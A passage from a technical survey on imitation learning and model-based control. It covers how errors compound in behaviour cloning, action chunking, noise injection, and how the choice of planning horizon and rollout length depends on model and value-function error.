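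The main assumption is that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. Bagnell had called this kind of assumption generally far too strict. The kart experiment does not satisfy it, since a linear function of the pixels can hardly reproduce a human driver, so DAgger's large advantage there doesn't contradict the theorem. Large neural networks probably come closer to satisfying it. When Foster and colleagues cloned expert policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall, measured as a share of the total reward, did not grow with episode length, and in the Atari game it fell slightly. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

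### Exponential growth in a stable world

A learner can match the expert exactly when the actions are "left" and "right", but it almost never does when the action is a steering angle. The expert might turn the wheel by 3.00 degrees and the learner by 3.02, which counts as an error. The error rate ε is therefore 1 however good the learner is, and bounds that depend on it are useless. The analysis has to use the size of the errors instead, so it again matters whether the system shrinks or amplifies them.

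Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, asked what happens in systems that shrink errors. They use a strong property called exponential incremental stability. Take any two starting states and any two sequences of actions. The system has this property if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

gap after t steps ≤ Cρ^t × (starting gap) + C × Σ ρ^(t−k) × (gap between the two actions at step k),

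where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. The effect of every disturbance dies away exponentially. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a starting gap of 10 centimetres shrinks to about 3.5 in ten steps, and a constant action error of size a never adds more than 10a. A system is open-loop stable if it has this property without any feedback, and closed-loop stable if it has it while the expert's policy is in control.

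Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation can fail badly even when a system is stable in both senses. They constructed a family of problems, with smooth dynamics and smooth, deterministic experts, in which a learner can make its error on the expert's states very small. But for any learner that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, there is a problem in the family on which its error in use is larger by a factor of order 1.05^T over T steps, up to a ceiling set by how sharply the policy can bend. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help. The result holds for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, including those that know the cost function.

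The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has two state variables, x and y. In the demonstrations near the origin, x is always zero and y halves at every step. In both systems, y pushes x by 0.375y per step, and the expert exactly cancels this push. The systems differ in how x behaves:

- In system A, x alone would grow by a factor of 1.25 per step. But x also pushes y the opposite way, y pushes back on x, and together they settle down.
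- In system B, x is multiplied by about −0.94 per step, so it shrinks while changing sign.

Both systems are therefore stable without control. A learner that copies the expert cancels the push from y, which in system A was the only thing keeping x from growing. The learner can still respond to x itself, and since any smooth policy is roughly linear near the origin, this response has the form ax for some number a. Then x is multiplied by 1.25 + a in system A and by a − 0.94 in system B. It shrinks in A only if a is below −0.25, and in B only if a is above −0.06. No value of a achieves both, and the best compromise makes x grow by about 9% per step in each system. Each expert uses the right value of a for its own system, but these demonstrations don't reveal that value because x is zero in all of them.

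In another part of the state space, the expert follows a complicated curve that a finite number of demonstrations cannot determine exactly. The learner's small error there moves x away from zero, and the loop amplifies that deviation from then on. A learner that did nothing would avoid the growth, but it would fail to copy the expert from the first step.

The learned feedback rule amplifies errors here, not the world or the expert, because it responds to a small deviation in a way that makes it larger. The growth factor L for an acting agent's errors therefore depends on both the world and the policy. Measuring L on the uncontrolled system, or with the expert in control, can give a reassuringly low value that does not apply to the learner. If the learner knew the true dynamics, it could restrict itself to policies that shrink errors. Engineers use this idea in robust control when they fix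 a stabilising feedback in advance.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested a four-variable version of the construction, with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. As training went on, the cloned policy's validation error fell while its error when deployed rose. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first, but the system damped their effects, and over longer runs random actions did better than every learned policy.

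### Ways around the bound

The proof requires a smooth policy that responds only to the current state, with no randomness that depends on the state. Dropping any of these restrictions can make the construction fail. Suppose x is multiplied at every step by either 1.1 or −1.1, always with the same sign, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that alternates between adding 1.1x and subtracting it brings x to zero within two steps, though the first step may multiply x by 2.2. If the policy instead tosses a coin at every step to choose between adding and subtracting, the chance that x is still not zero after t steps is 1 in 2^t. A policy with a memory can infer the sign from the effect of its last action and then cancel x.

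These tricks are too artificial for a real robot, but some popular methods also fall outside the theorem. One is Diffusion Policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action. It did better than plain cloning in the four-variable test. Engineers usually justify such methods by saying they can copy experts who solve a task in several ways. Simchowitz and colleagues' results suggest that they may also help when the expert always solves it the same way.

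Better data can solve the problem even for simple policies. If the expert's states are spread out in every direction around its usual path, and the system is stable under the expert's control, error in use grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, T. Without that spread, error can grow as 2^T for every learner and every kind of policy, as Simchowitz and colleagues showed by constructing systems that are stable only under the expert's control. The construction needs more state variables for longer horizons, about 43 for 100 steps.

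These are worst cases, and the theorems don't establish how common they are. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its shortfall did not grow with the horizon. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* likewise found that plain cloning gave excellent results on the benchmarks tested, and called for new benchmarks that include the problems seen in real robotics.

### Acting without looking

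In action chunking, a policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them all out before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is open-loop stable, even though chunking seems to go against the case for frequent replanning.

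A learned feedback rule can amplify an error only when it responds to an observation, while a stable system shrinks the error between observations. In a simplified example, each response can triple an error and the system shrinks it by 10% per step. The error can grow if the policy observes every step, but if it commits to chunks of 11 actions, the system shrinks the error by a factor of 3.2 between observations, which more than offsets the tripling. The chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of the amplification, so fairly short chunks are enough. The policy's error when it runs is then at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, regardless of the horizon.

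The theorem requires that each chunk could have come from simulating a policy in some imagined system that the policy keeps stable, but that system does not have to resemble the real one. This is a rare case in which a model's stability matters more than its accuracy, although accuracy still affects how well the chunks match the expert's actions.

Zhang and colleagues ran a six-variable version of Simchowitz and colleagues' system, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. Policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions all fitted the expert's data almost perfectly, with a training error of at most 0.000001. In use, the error of the policy that looked at every step still grew exponentially, and chunking reduced this growth.

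They also tested a simulated robot arm on a difficult tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, training three models per setting and running each 50 times. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Very long chunks lowered it again, since 32 actions at 20 per second mean 1.6 seconds without a new observation. Predicting many actions but executing only the first helped much less. The expert was deterministic and the policies saw the full state, so varied demonstrations and hidden information cannot explain the gain. Chunking suits the arm because the policy only sets target positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards them, which makes the system the policy controls stable. Simple chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller.

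A planner that replans at every step is also a feedback rule, because each observation changes its next action. The chunking theorem is about imitation and doesn't apply directly to planning, but the mechanism could be the same. If the model is wrong about how the system responds to corrections, replanning can amplify a deviation that would otherwise have died out. Replanning did help in Alrasheed and colleagues' robot-arm test, so engineers have to measure the effect of feedback for each system.

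### Adding noise to the demonstrations

When a system is unstable without control, the learner has to see how the expert recovers. DAgger does this by querying the expert repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single round of data collection can be enough. The expert acts as usual, but the engineer adds random noise to each action before the system carries it out and records the action the expert intended. For example, if a robot's driver holds the joystick straight and the noise turns the wheels slightly left, the next recorded action is a correction to the right.

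Noise added to the actions doesn't need to reach every possible state, because the learner's mistakes also enter the system through its actions. The noise pushes the system in the same directions as those mistakes would, and furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest. If the system is stable under the expert's control and the policies and dynamics are smooth, the learner's error when deployed grows at most in proportion to T.

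Some demonstrations must stay free of noise. With many action variables, random noise nearly always moves the system a certain distance from the expert's path, so the recordings contain almost no states on the path itself. A policy can fit such data perfectly and still be wrong on that path. Zhang and colleagues proved that noisy data alone cannot prevent this error, and that the error grows with the noise. Using half clean and half noisy demonstrations removes it, which allows much larger noise.

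Noise injection was tested on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, in episodes of 300 steps. For HalfCheetah, where each action variable ranges from −1 to 1, the largest noise shifted each variable by about 0.4. Noise injection performed about as well as DAgger, which used the same number of demonstrations split over five rounds. On the humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies produced poor data. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic. The share of clean demonstrations mattered little once there were enough noisy ones.

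Noise injection needs an expert who can recover from every disturbance, and a setting where disturbances do no harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a poor choice for robots doing very delicate work. The proof also assumes that the expert's actions change smoothly with the state, which is not always true when the expert is a model predictive controller.

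## Which planning horizon performs best when the model is inaccurate

How far ahead an agent should plan depends on how much performance it loses by stopping early, as well as on its model's trusted horizon. Two lines of theory compare this loss with the loss from model error. Both study certainty equivalence, in which an agent estimates a model from data and then plans as if the model were exactly right. In the work from reinforcement learning, an intermediate horizon is usually best, while in the work from control theory, the best horizon is often either the shortest possible or the longest.

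### The discount factor as a guard against overfitting

In supervised learning, a very flexible model trained on a few examples tends to fit the noise in them. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) argued in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planners overfit in the same way, and that a lower discount factor limits this. Their agent plans with a discount factor γ, but they evaluate its policy in the real world with the true discount factor, γ_eval. The planning loss is the difference in value between the best possible policy and this one, in the state where that difference is largest.

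The argument rests on counting policies. Fix the states, actions and rewards, and let the dynamics of the world be anything at all. Some policies are optimal for at least one choice of dynamics, and others are optimal for none. Jiang and colleagues proved three facts about the set of policies that can be optimal at a given γ:

- At γ = 0 the set contains a single policy, as long as no state has two equally rewarding best actions. The agent just takes the highest immediate reward, so the dynamics are irrelevant.
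- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- With S states and A actions, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies once γ is high enough, unless the highest reward is available in every state.

For ten states and two actions, the number of policies therefore grows from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024.

The second fact follows from slowing the world down. Suppose a policy is optimal in some world at γ = 0.5, and that world is then changed so that at each step it stays in the same state with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves as before. At γ = 0.9, every policy in the slowed world is worth exactly five times its value in the original world at γ = 0.5, so the same policy is still optimal. The third fact holds because, for almost any policy, it is possible to build a world in which following the policy leads permanently to the best state and departing from it leads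 permanently to a worse one. If the agent looks far enough ahead, that difference outweighs any immediate reward.

A learned model is an estimate of the environment's dynamics. When the discount factor γ is high, many policies could be optimal, and noise in a small data set can determine which one looks best. Lowering γ reduces the number of these policies, and so reduces the risk of picking the wrong one because of noise. This problem is closely related to model exploitation, but here the model's errors come only from having too few observations.

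The resulting bound applies when the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, and has observed the outcome of each action n times in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is at most

R_max(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAK/δ)/(2n)),

where K is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ_eval) and 1/(1 − γ), and it vanishes when γ reaches γ_eval. The second term is the cost of an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data but grows with γ, partly because K grows and partly because of the squared effective horizon, which also appears in the simulation lemma.

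If h is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) and s is the square root, then with R_max = 1 and γ_eval = 0.99, the bound is 100 − h + 2sh². Treating s as constant, this is smallest at h = 1/(4s), so the best effective horizon grows with the square root of the number of observations. The theorem explains why there is a trade-off, but its bound is far too pessimistic to help an engineer pick a discount factor. With ten states, two actions, K = 1,024 and δ = 0.05, the agent would need about 10,000 observations of every action in every state to justify a horizon of roughly ten steps. Even then, the bound on the loss is 95 out of a possible 100.

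Counting policies also works only if the agent knows the rewards. If the rewards could vary as freely as the dynamics, every policy could be optimal at every γ. Jiang and colleagues proved a second bound for unknown rewards, which replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. They showed in simulations that this complexity rises with γ, but did not prove it.

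### Random problems and tree search

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led at random to one of five next states, the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true discount factor was 0.99. The agent received between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten random actions each. It built a model by counting what happened, then planned with each of eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99.

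The planning loss was U-shaped in γ. Averaged over the problems, the best γ rose from roughly 0.4 with the least data to roughly 0.65 with the most. These values correspond to effective horizons of about 1.7 and 2.9 steps, while the true discount factor corresponds to 100 steps. The best γ also rose with more data in almost every individual problem. In a similar test with known rewards, raising γ always improved the policy's performance in the learned model, but past an intermediate value it worsened performance in the real problem, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

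The extremely short horizons are probably due in large part to the test problems. When each action can send the agent to any of half the states, the action's effects fade within a few steps, so looking further ahead gains little. The delivery robot may have to drive for a minute before it earns any reward, so a three-step horizon would be useless without a good terminal value.

An agent can face the same trade-off with a perfect simulator if it has little time to compute. UCT, a tree-search method, estimates the value of each action by simulating many trajectories from the current state. Jiang and colleagues ran it on RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover decides which rocks to sample without being sure which are valuable. Although episodes lasted hundreds of steps, an intermediate search depth of well under 20 steps earned the most reward with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated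 trajectories per decision. The best depth rose with the number of trajectories. Even with an exact simulator, a small sample of trajectories gives only a rough estimate of what each action leads to, and deeper search needs a larger sample.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation. They split the recorded transitions into three parts, built a model from two of them and planned with each candidate γ. They then scored each policy, using the true discount factor, in a model built from the third part, and repeated this for the other two splits. No fixed γ did best at every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed value throughout. However, a model built from a small held-out set looks less random than the real world, which can favour short-sighted policies. Cross-validation also scores each policy inside a second learned model, so if neither model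 can represent friction, for example, the problem won't show up in the score.

### Prior knowledge and the structure of the problem

Data from earlier, similar tasks can also make a model more accurate. In *POMRL*, the agent faces a series of tasks with the same states and rewards but slightly different dynamics. It estimates each new model as a weighted average of the new data and its average estimate from earlier tasks. After t tasks, the weight on the earlier estimate is 1/(σ²(1 + 1/t)m + 1), where m is the number of new observations of each action in each state, and σ is the largest difference between any transition probability and its average over tasks. With σ = 0.1 and many earlier tasks, this weight is 95% when m = 5 and 50% when m = 100. In a random problem with ten states, putting more weight on a correct prior lowered the planning loss and raised the best discount factor with the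 same amount of new data. An agent can therefore plan further ahead as it gains experience of other tasks, provided that they are similar to the current one.

The best horizon also depends on the problem. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, start from the fact that in any problem with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy stops changing once the discount factor is high enough. This threshold is the Blackwell discount factor. Planning beyond it brings no benefit even with a perfect model, but still exposes the agent to model error. Below the threshold, Lefebvre and Durand split the planning loss into a bias, which is the loss from a short horizon when the model is perfect, and a variance, which is the further loss from planning with a learned model. Their bounds on both depend on two properties of the problem:

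- Action variation is the most by which the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It ranges from 0 to 2.
- Value-function variation is the largest difference in value between any two states under the optimal policy.

If action variation is zero, the agent has no influence on where it goes next and loses nothing by maximising immediate reward. If value-function variation is small, it hardly matters where the agent ends up. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions don't affect how later ones turn out. The delivery robot is at the other extreme, because its actions determine where it goes and some places are much better than others. The bounds show when an agent loses little by using a short horizon, but they don't directly give the best horizon, because low values of these two properties reduce both the bias and the variance.

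Lefebvre and Durand then looked at agents that can't observe the full state. They took 10,000 random problems with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. As the number of observations fell, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall too, and short horizons lost less reward. With only one observation left, the agent can't tell any states apart, and maximising immediate reward is optimal. However, these agents responded only to their latest observation. An agent with a memory could work out more about its state and might still benefit from a longer horizon.

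They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with varying amounts of noise added to the sensor readings. Without noise, the highest discount factor tested, 0.98, worked best. With moderate noise, lower discount factors could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These agents used PPO, a model-free method, so the experiment is evidence about discounting under noisy observations, not errors in a world model.

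### When the plan ends in a terminal value

The planners in Jiang and colleagues' random problems have no terminal value. For a controller that has one, the best horizon depends on whether the terminal value or the model is more accurate. Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023) worked this out for linear-quadratic control in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and action. The delivery robot's task of staying near the centre line roughly fits this description if the cost is its squared distance from the line plus its squared steering effort.

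The true value function in this setting is also quadratic, so a terminal value is just a matrix of coefficients. Let p be the error in this matrix, and let m be the largest error in the model's own coefficients. A controller that plans N steps ahead in effect updates its terminal value N − 1 times with the model, and then picks the action that looks best one step ahead. Each update changes the error in two ways:

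- It multiplies the existing error by a factor r, which is below 1 because the effects of a disturbance die out under good control.
- It adds a new error of at most c × m, where c is a constant, because the model used for the update is slightly wrong.

After N − 1 updates, the error is at most r^(N−1)p + cm(1 + r + … + r^(N−2)). With F = cm/(1 − r), this simplifies to

error(N) = F + r^(N−1)(p − F).

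The error of a rollout follows the same kind of recursion, but with L in place of r and a starting value of zero instead of p. Also, r can be below 1 even when L is above 1, because r describes the system under control.

F is the level at which each update adds as much error as it removes. If p is above F, every additional planning step reduces the error, so the best horizon is unlimited. If p is below F, every additional step increases the error, so the best horizon is a single step. An intermediate horizon is never best. The table shows both cases for r = 0.5, c = 1 and m = 0.05, which give F = 0.1.

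| Planning horizon N | Error with a poor terminal value, p = 1 | Error with a good terminal value, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| unlimited | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Shi and colleagues proved that the controller's average cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a constant times (m + error(N))². Moving from a one-step horizon to an unlimited one divides this bound by 49 with the poor terminal value, but multiplies it by 4.6 with the good one. A ten-step horizon gives practically the same bound as an unlimited one.

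If the controller calculates the terminal value exactly from the learned model, updating the value with that model leaves it unchanged, so the planning horizon makes no difference. Planning a single step ahead helps only if the terminal value contains information that the model lacks, perhaps because the agent learned the value from rewards in the real environment.

The opposite case is a terminal value of zero, which is common in practice. Shi and colleagues proved that their bound then always falls as the horizon grows. A controller with a horizon of N = 1 would do nothing, because acting is penalized immediately and its benefits come only after the plan ends. This is consistent with Alrasheed and colleagues' test, in which short rollouts failed with a perfect simulator.

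### Assumptions behind the all-or-nothing result

The formula above is a simplified version of a theorem for systems that some controller can stabilise. For systems that the controller can steer to any state, Shi and colleagues proved a more detailed version with two shrinkage rates. Errors shrink faster beyond the controllability index, which is the number of steps the controller needs to be able to push the state in every direction. For some values of p, the bound first rises with N and then falls, but it is still lowest either at N = 1 or as N approaches infinity. When a long horizon is better, one slightly longer than the controllability index can be nearly as good as an unlimited one.

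Both versions assume linear dynamics, a fully measured state and no limits on the states or actions. They also require very small errors. The sum of m and the error after N − 1 updates must be at most 1/(40Υ⁴P²), where P is the size of the true value matrix and Υ is an upper limit on P and on the size of the system's own matrices. If P and Υ are both 2, the sum can be at most about 0.0004. The errors in the table are much larger, so they illustrate the pattern, but the guarantee would not cover them. With large enough errors, the controller may fail to stabilise the system.

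The theorem also gives only a worst-case result. Its horizon minimises an upper bound covering every model within m of the truth, so a particular model may do best at another horizon. Shi and colleagues checked this on five random systems with ten state variables, using five inaccurate models for each. The model errors exceeded the theorem's limit, but most of the 25 controllers still did best either at N = 1 or at a long horizon. A few did best at N = 2 or 3, but only slightly better than at a long horizon.

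If the agent keeps learning while it acts, the best horizon changes over time. Shi and colleagues analysed a controller with a zero terminal value that regularly re-estimates its model. Each additional planning step multiplies the error from cutting the plan short by a factor μ, which is below 1, while the model error shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(1/4) after t time steps. To balance the two errors, the horizon should grow as ln t/(4 ln(1/μ)). With μ = 0.9, this gives 16 steps after a thousand time steps and 32 after a million. The total excess cost then grows only about as fast as the square root of time. With a fixed horizon, it can grow in proportion to time, because the error from cutting the plan short remains even after the controller has learned the system perfectly.

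### Controllers with limited actions

Real motors have limited power. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems*, derived a bound for certainty-equivalence MPC with limits on the actions and no terminal value. If V is the lowest possible total cost, the controller's cost is at most

((1 + α)V + β)/(1 − ξ − η).

The quantities α, β and ξ are zero for a perfect model and grow with the model error. In Liu and colleagues' example, they also grow with the horizon. The quantity η represents the performance lost by planning over a short horizon, and it shrinks as the horizon grows. The bound holds only if ξ + η is below 1. This condition also guarantees that the controller stabilises the system.

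They compared horizons from 6 to 10 steps on an unstable system with two state variables. With a model error of up to 0.005, the bound was lowest at seven steps. But the controllers' actual cost was only 0.02% to 0.05% above the lowest possible cost and barely changed with the horizon. The bound's minimum at seven steps came mostly from the slack added by the many inequalities in the proof. For this system, an engineer could reasonably choose the horizon based on computing time alone.

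Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024) extended the analysis to nonlinear systems in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*. They bounded the ratio between the controller's cost and the lowest possible cost. One term in the bound falls as 1/N. The others grow with N and with the error ε in the model's parameters, at a rate that depends on the stretch factor L. The table keeps only the fastest-growing terms, omits constants and assumes that prediction errors are proportional to ε.

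| Stretch per step (L) | Excess over the lowest possible cost | How the best horizon grows as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1/N + Nε | as 1/ε^(1/2) |
| 1 | 1/N + N⁴ε | as 1/ε^(1/5) |
| above 1 | 1/N + L^(4N)ε | roughly as ln(1/ε) |

If a model becomes 100 times more accurate, the horizon that gives the best bound becomes ten times longer when L is below 1, but only 2.5 times longer when L is 1. When L is 1.1, that horizon grows by at most about 12 steps. Trusted horizons depend on L in a similar way.

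Liu and colleagues caution that their bound is conservative and recommend the horizon it gives only as a rough starting point for tuning. Their analysis also assumes that the model is right about where the system comes to rest. A robot whose wheels always pull slightly to one side would violate this assumption if its model did not include the pull. The analysis leaves out limits on the state, such as walls the robot must not hit, because staying within them generally requires a robust controller.

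### Why the two theories give different answers

Whether an intermediate horizon is best depends on how quickly the benefits and harms of a longer plan accumulate. In the one-rate formula for linear control, the terminal value's error shrinks at the rate r and the accumulated model error approaches its limit at the same rate, so their sum only rises or only falls as the horizon grows. If the rates differ, the sum can have a minimum at an intermediate horizon. Suppose the error of a poor terminal value, p = 1, halves with each step, while model errors of 0.05 per step shrink by only 10% per step. The total is 1 at N = 1, falls to 0.23 at N = 5 and then climbs towards 0.5. Real systems have many directions in which errors shrink at different rates, which could explain why a few controllers in Shi and colleagues' simulations did best with two or three steps. In the bound from Jiang and colleagues,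 the benefit of looking further ahead grows in proportion to the effective horizon and the harm from model error grows at least with its square, so an intermediate horizon is usually best.

The theories seem to contradict each other most directly when there is no terminal value. Jiang and colleagues' results favour planning less far than the true horizon, while Shi and colleagues' bound favours planning as far as possible. They differ in how much harm model errors can do. Shi and colleagues assume a model that is already good enough to stabilise the system, so the accumulated error can never exceed F, and ignoring the future can do much more harm than that error. In the random problems, the agent with the least data had on average only two or three samples of each action in each state, so its model was poor, and Jiang and colleagues' bound allows every error to affect all later rewards.

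The effect of model error also depends on the kind of decision. In linear-quadratic control, a small model error changes the action slightly, and near the optimum, performance worsens only with the square of that change. When an agent chooses between separate actions, a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and searching through hundreds of policies makes it more likely that one looks good by chance.

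The delivery robot makes both kinds of decision. Steering along a corridor is close to linear-quadratic control, so a very short plan may be enough if the robot has learned a good terminal value from real trips. Choosing between two corridors that it has rarely used is more like one of the random problems, where a long plan made with a poor model can be worse than a shorter one. A single horizon tuned for the whole robot may therefore be wrong for one of these decisions.

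## How long model rollouts should be when they train a policy

An agent that uses its model only for training can start a rollout from any state it has recorded, whereas a planner has to start from wherever the agent is now. The delivery robot can practise the last ten metres before a door without predicting the five-minute drive that leads there, so each rollout can be far shorter than the task. Researchers have had good results with rollouts of one step and of several hundred. The best length depends on how accurate the model is and on how wrong the value function is where the rollout ends.

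### Branching from real states

Many earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so a rollout had to be as long as the task itself, and their developers tested them on shortened versions of the standard benchmarks. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, separated the two lengths with an algorithm called model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). It repeats four steps:

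1. Train an ensemble of seven neural networks on all the real transitions recorded so far.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy and record what happens.
3. Pick recorded states at random and predict k steps from each one, using the current policy to choose actions and a random member of the ensemble to make each prediction.
4. Store the predicted transitions, and use them to update the policy and value function with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm.

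For every real step, MBPO generates 400 rollouts and makes 20 to 40 policy updates, which is more than model-free algorithms can usually make without becoming unstable. Branching from real states goes back to Dyna, a 1990 design by Richard Sutton that amounts to MBPO with one-step rollouts (k = 1).

Rollouts longer than one step are useful because recorded states come from older policies. Suppose the delivery robot used to drive close to the left wall and has since learned to drive down the middle of the corridor. Most of its recorded positions are near the wall. A longer rollout under the current policy takes it to the middle, where it now needs practice, but each additional step also adds model error.

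### Two bounds on the best length

Janner and colleagues tried to calculate the best k from two quantities. The policy shift, ε_π, is the largest difference in any state between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. The model error, ε_m, is the share of probability that the model misplaces in one step, averaged over the states in the data. Both lie between 0 and 1. With R for the largest reward, their Theorem 4.2 guarantees, after some rearranging, that

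real return ≥ return in branched rollouts − (2R/(1 − γ)) × [γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + 2ε_π + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)].

One more step of rollout lowers the first term in the square brackets by γ^k ε_π, which is at most ε_π, and raises the last term by at least 2ε_π, even if the model is perfect on the recorded data. The increase is therefore at least twice the decrease, so the bound, taken literally, is best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. The bound is this pessimistic because its proof makes no assumption about how well the model generalises, so it has to allow for the possibility that a small change in the policy could take the agent to states where the model is useless.

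Janner and colleagues then measured how well models actually generalise. They trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and tested the model on each new version. Its error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. This justified replacing the assumed error with ε_m′, the model's error under the current policy. The result is Theorem 4.3:

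real return ≥ return in branched rollouts − (2R/(1 − γ)) × [γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m′].

Now one more step gains γ^k ε_π and costs ε_m′, so lengthening the rollout helps as long as the gain is larger. The best length is the smallest k for which

γ^k ≤ ε_m′/ε_π.

With γ = 0.99 and a policy shift of 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 230 steps for a model error of 0.01. Halving the model error adds about 69 steps. If the model error is at least as large as the policy shift, the best length is zero, because slightly outdated real data is better than predicted data. An agent that frequently collects new data has a small policy shift, so it benefits less from long rollouts.

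The formula shows which quantities matter, but it is a poor guide to actual rollout lengths. In the 69-step example, the bound allows the real return to fall short of the predicted one by about 1,690R, although no return can exceed 100R. Like the simulation lemma, it assumes that every model error is permanent and lowers the return as much as possible.

### What worked in practice

Janner and colleagues used much shorter rollouts than these. They tested MBPO on six simulated control tasks and chose a schedule for each one by hand:

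| Task | Rollout length |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, InvertedPendulum, Walker2d | 1 step throughout |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1 step, rising to 15 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 1 step, rising to 25 |
| Humanoid | 1 step, rising to 25 |

On Hopper and Ant, MBPO lengthened its rollouts as the model gained data, starting after 20,000 real steps and reaching the maximum length after 100,000. On Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC, which uses no model, learned only marginally faster when it made as many updates per real step as MBPO, so the predicted data accounted for most of MBPO's gain.

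In experiments on Hopper, rollouts fixed at one step kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained worse policies than shorter ones did, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Short rollouts showed little sign of model exploitation. The policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate them.

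One-step rollouts can train a policy for a 1,000-step task because distant consequences reach the policy through the value function. SAC treats each predicted transition as a separate example and updates the value of a state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This is called bootstrapping, because the value function learns partly from its own estimates. In MBPO, rollout length mainly determines which states the agent practises in, rather than how far ahead it looks.

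### One length for reaching states, another for learning from them

*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses separate rollouts to generate states and to train the policy. A 20-step distribution rollout starts from a recorded state and produces states like those the current policy would visit. The agent then starts 5-step training rollouts from a sample of these states, and adds up the predicted rewards and the value function's estimate for the last state.

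Training rollouts have to be short because gradients calculated through many steps can vary so much from one rollout to the next that learning becomes unstable. The algorithm improves the policy by calculating how a small change in its parameters would affect the total reward, which means following the effect of that change through every step of the rollout. The instability has little to do with model error and can occur even with an exact model if the system amplifies differences between states, because each step may multiply the effect again. Distribution rollouts don't have this problem, since the algorithm never calculates gradients through them, but model error still limits their length.

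Because its gradients were more accurate, the method also needed only one policy update per real step. On a standard set of control tasks, it needed about as little real data as MACURA, a strong method from 2024, and took one-sixteenth of the computing time on average. Kubo and colleagues used the same settings for every task. Even one agent with one model therefore has no single best rollout length, because the best length depends on how the algorithm uses the predictions.

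### Errors in the value function

The strongest evidence for very long rollouts comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Value functions tend to be too optimistic in this setting. The policy favours actions with high estimated values, including actions that nobody tried in the recordings. Some of those estimates are far too high, and the agent cannot correct them by trying the actions during training. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to other states.

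The usual remedies for over-optimistic value estimates are short rollouts and explicit conservatism, such as a penalty on predicted rewards where the models in an ensemble disagree. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that short rollouts make the optimism worse. After H predicted steps, the agent multiplies the estimated value of the final state by γ^H, which shrinks any error in that value by the same factor. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. The rest of the estimate consists of predicted rewards, which are usually less biased than the final value if the model generalises well.

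Longer rollouts therefore replace bootstrapping error with model error. A simplified calculation shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose that the value function is too high by ε in every state, and that the next predicted reward is off by δ. If the rollout stops now, the error is ε. If it continues for one step, the error is at most δ + γε. Continuing helps whenever

δ < (1 − γ)ε.

With γ = 0.99 and a value function that is off by 50, the rollout should continue until the error in a single predicted reward reaches 0.5. If the value function is off by only 2, the limit is 0.02, which a rollout will usually reach much sooner. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in linear control, where the best planning horizon is longer when the terminal value is less accurate.

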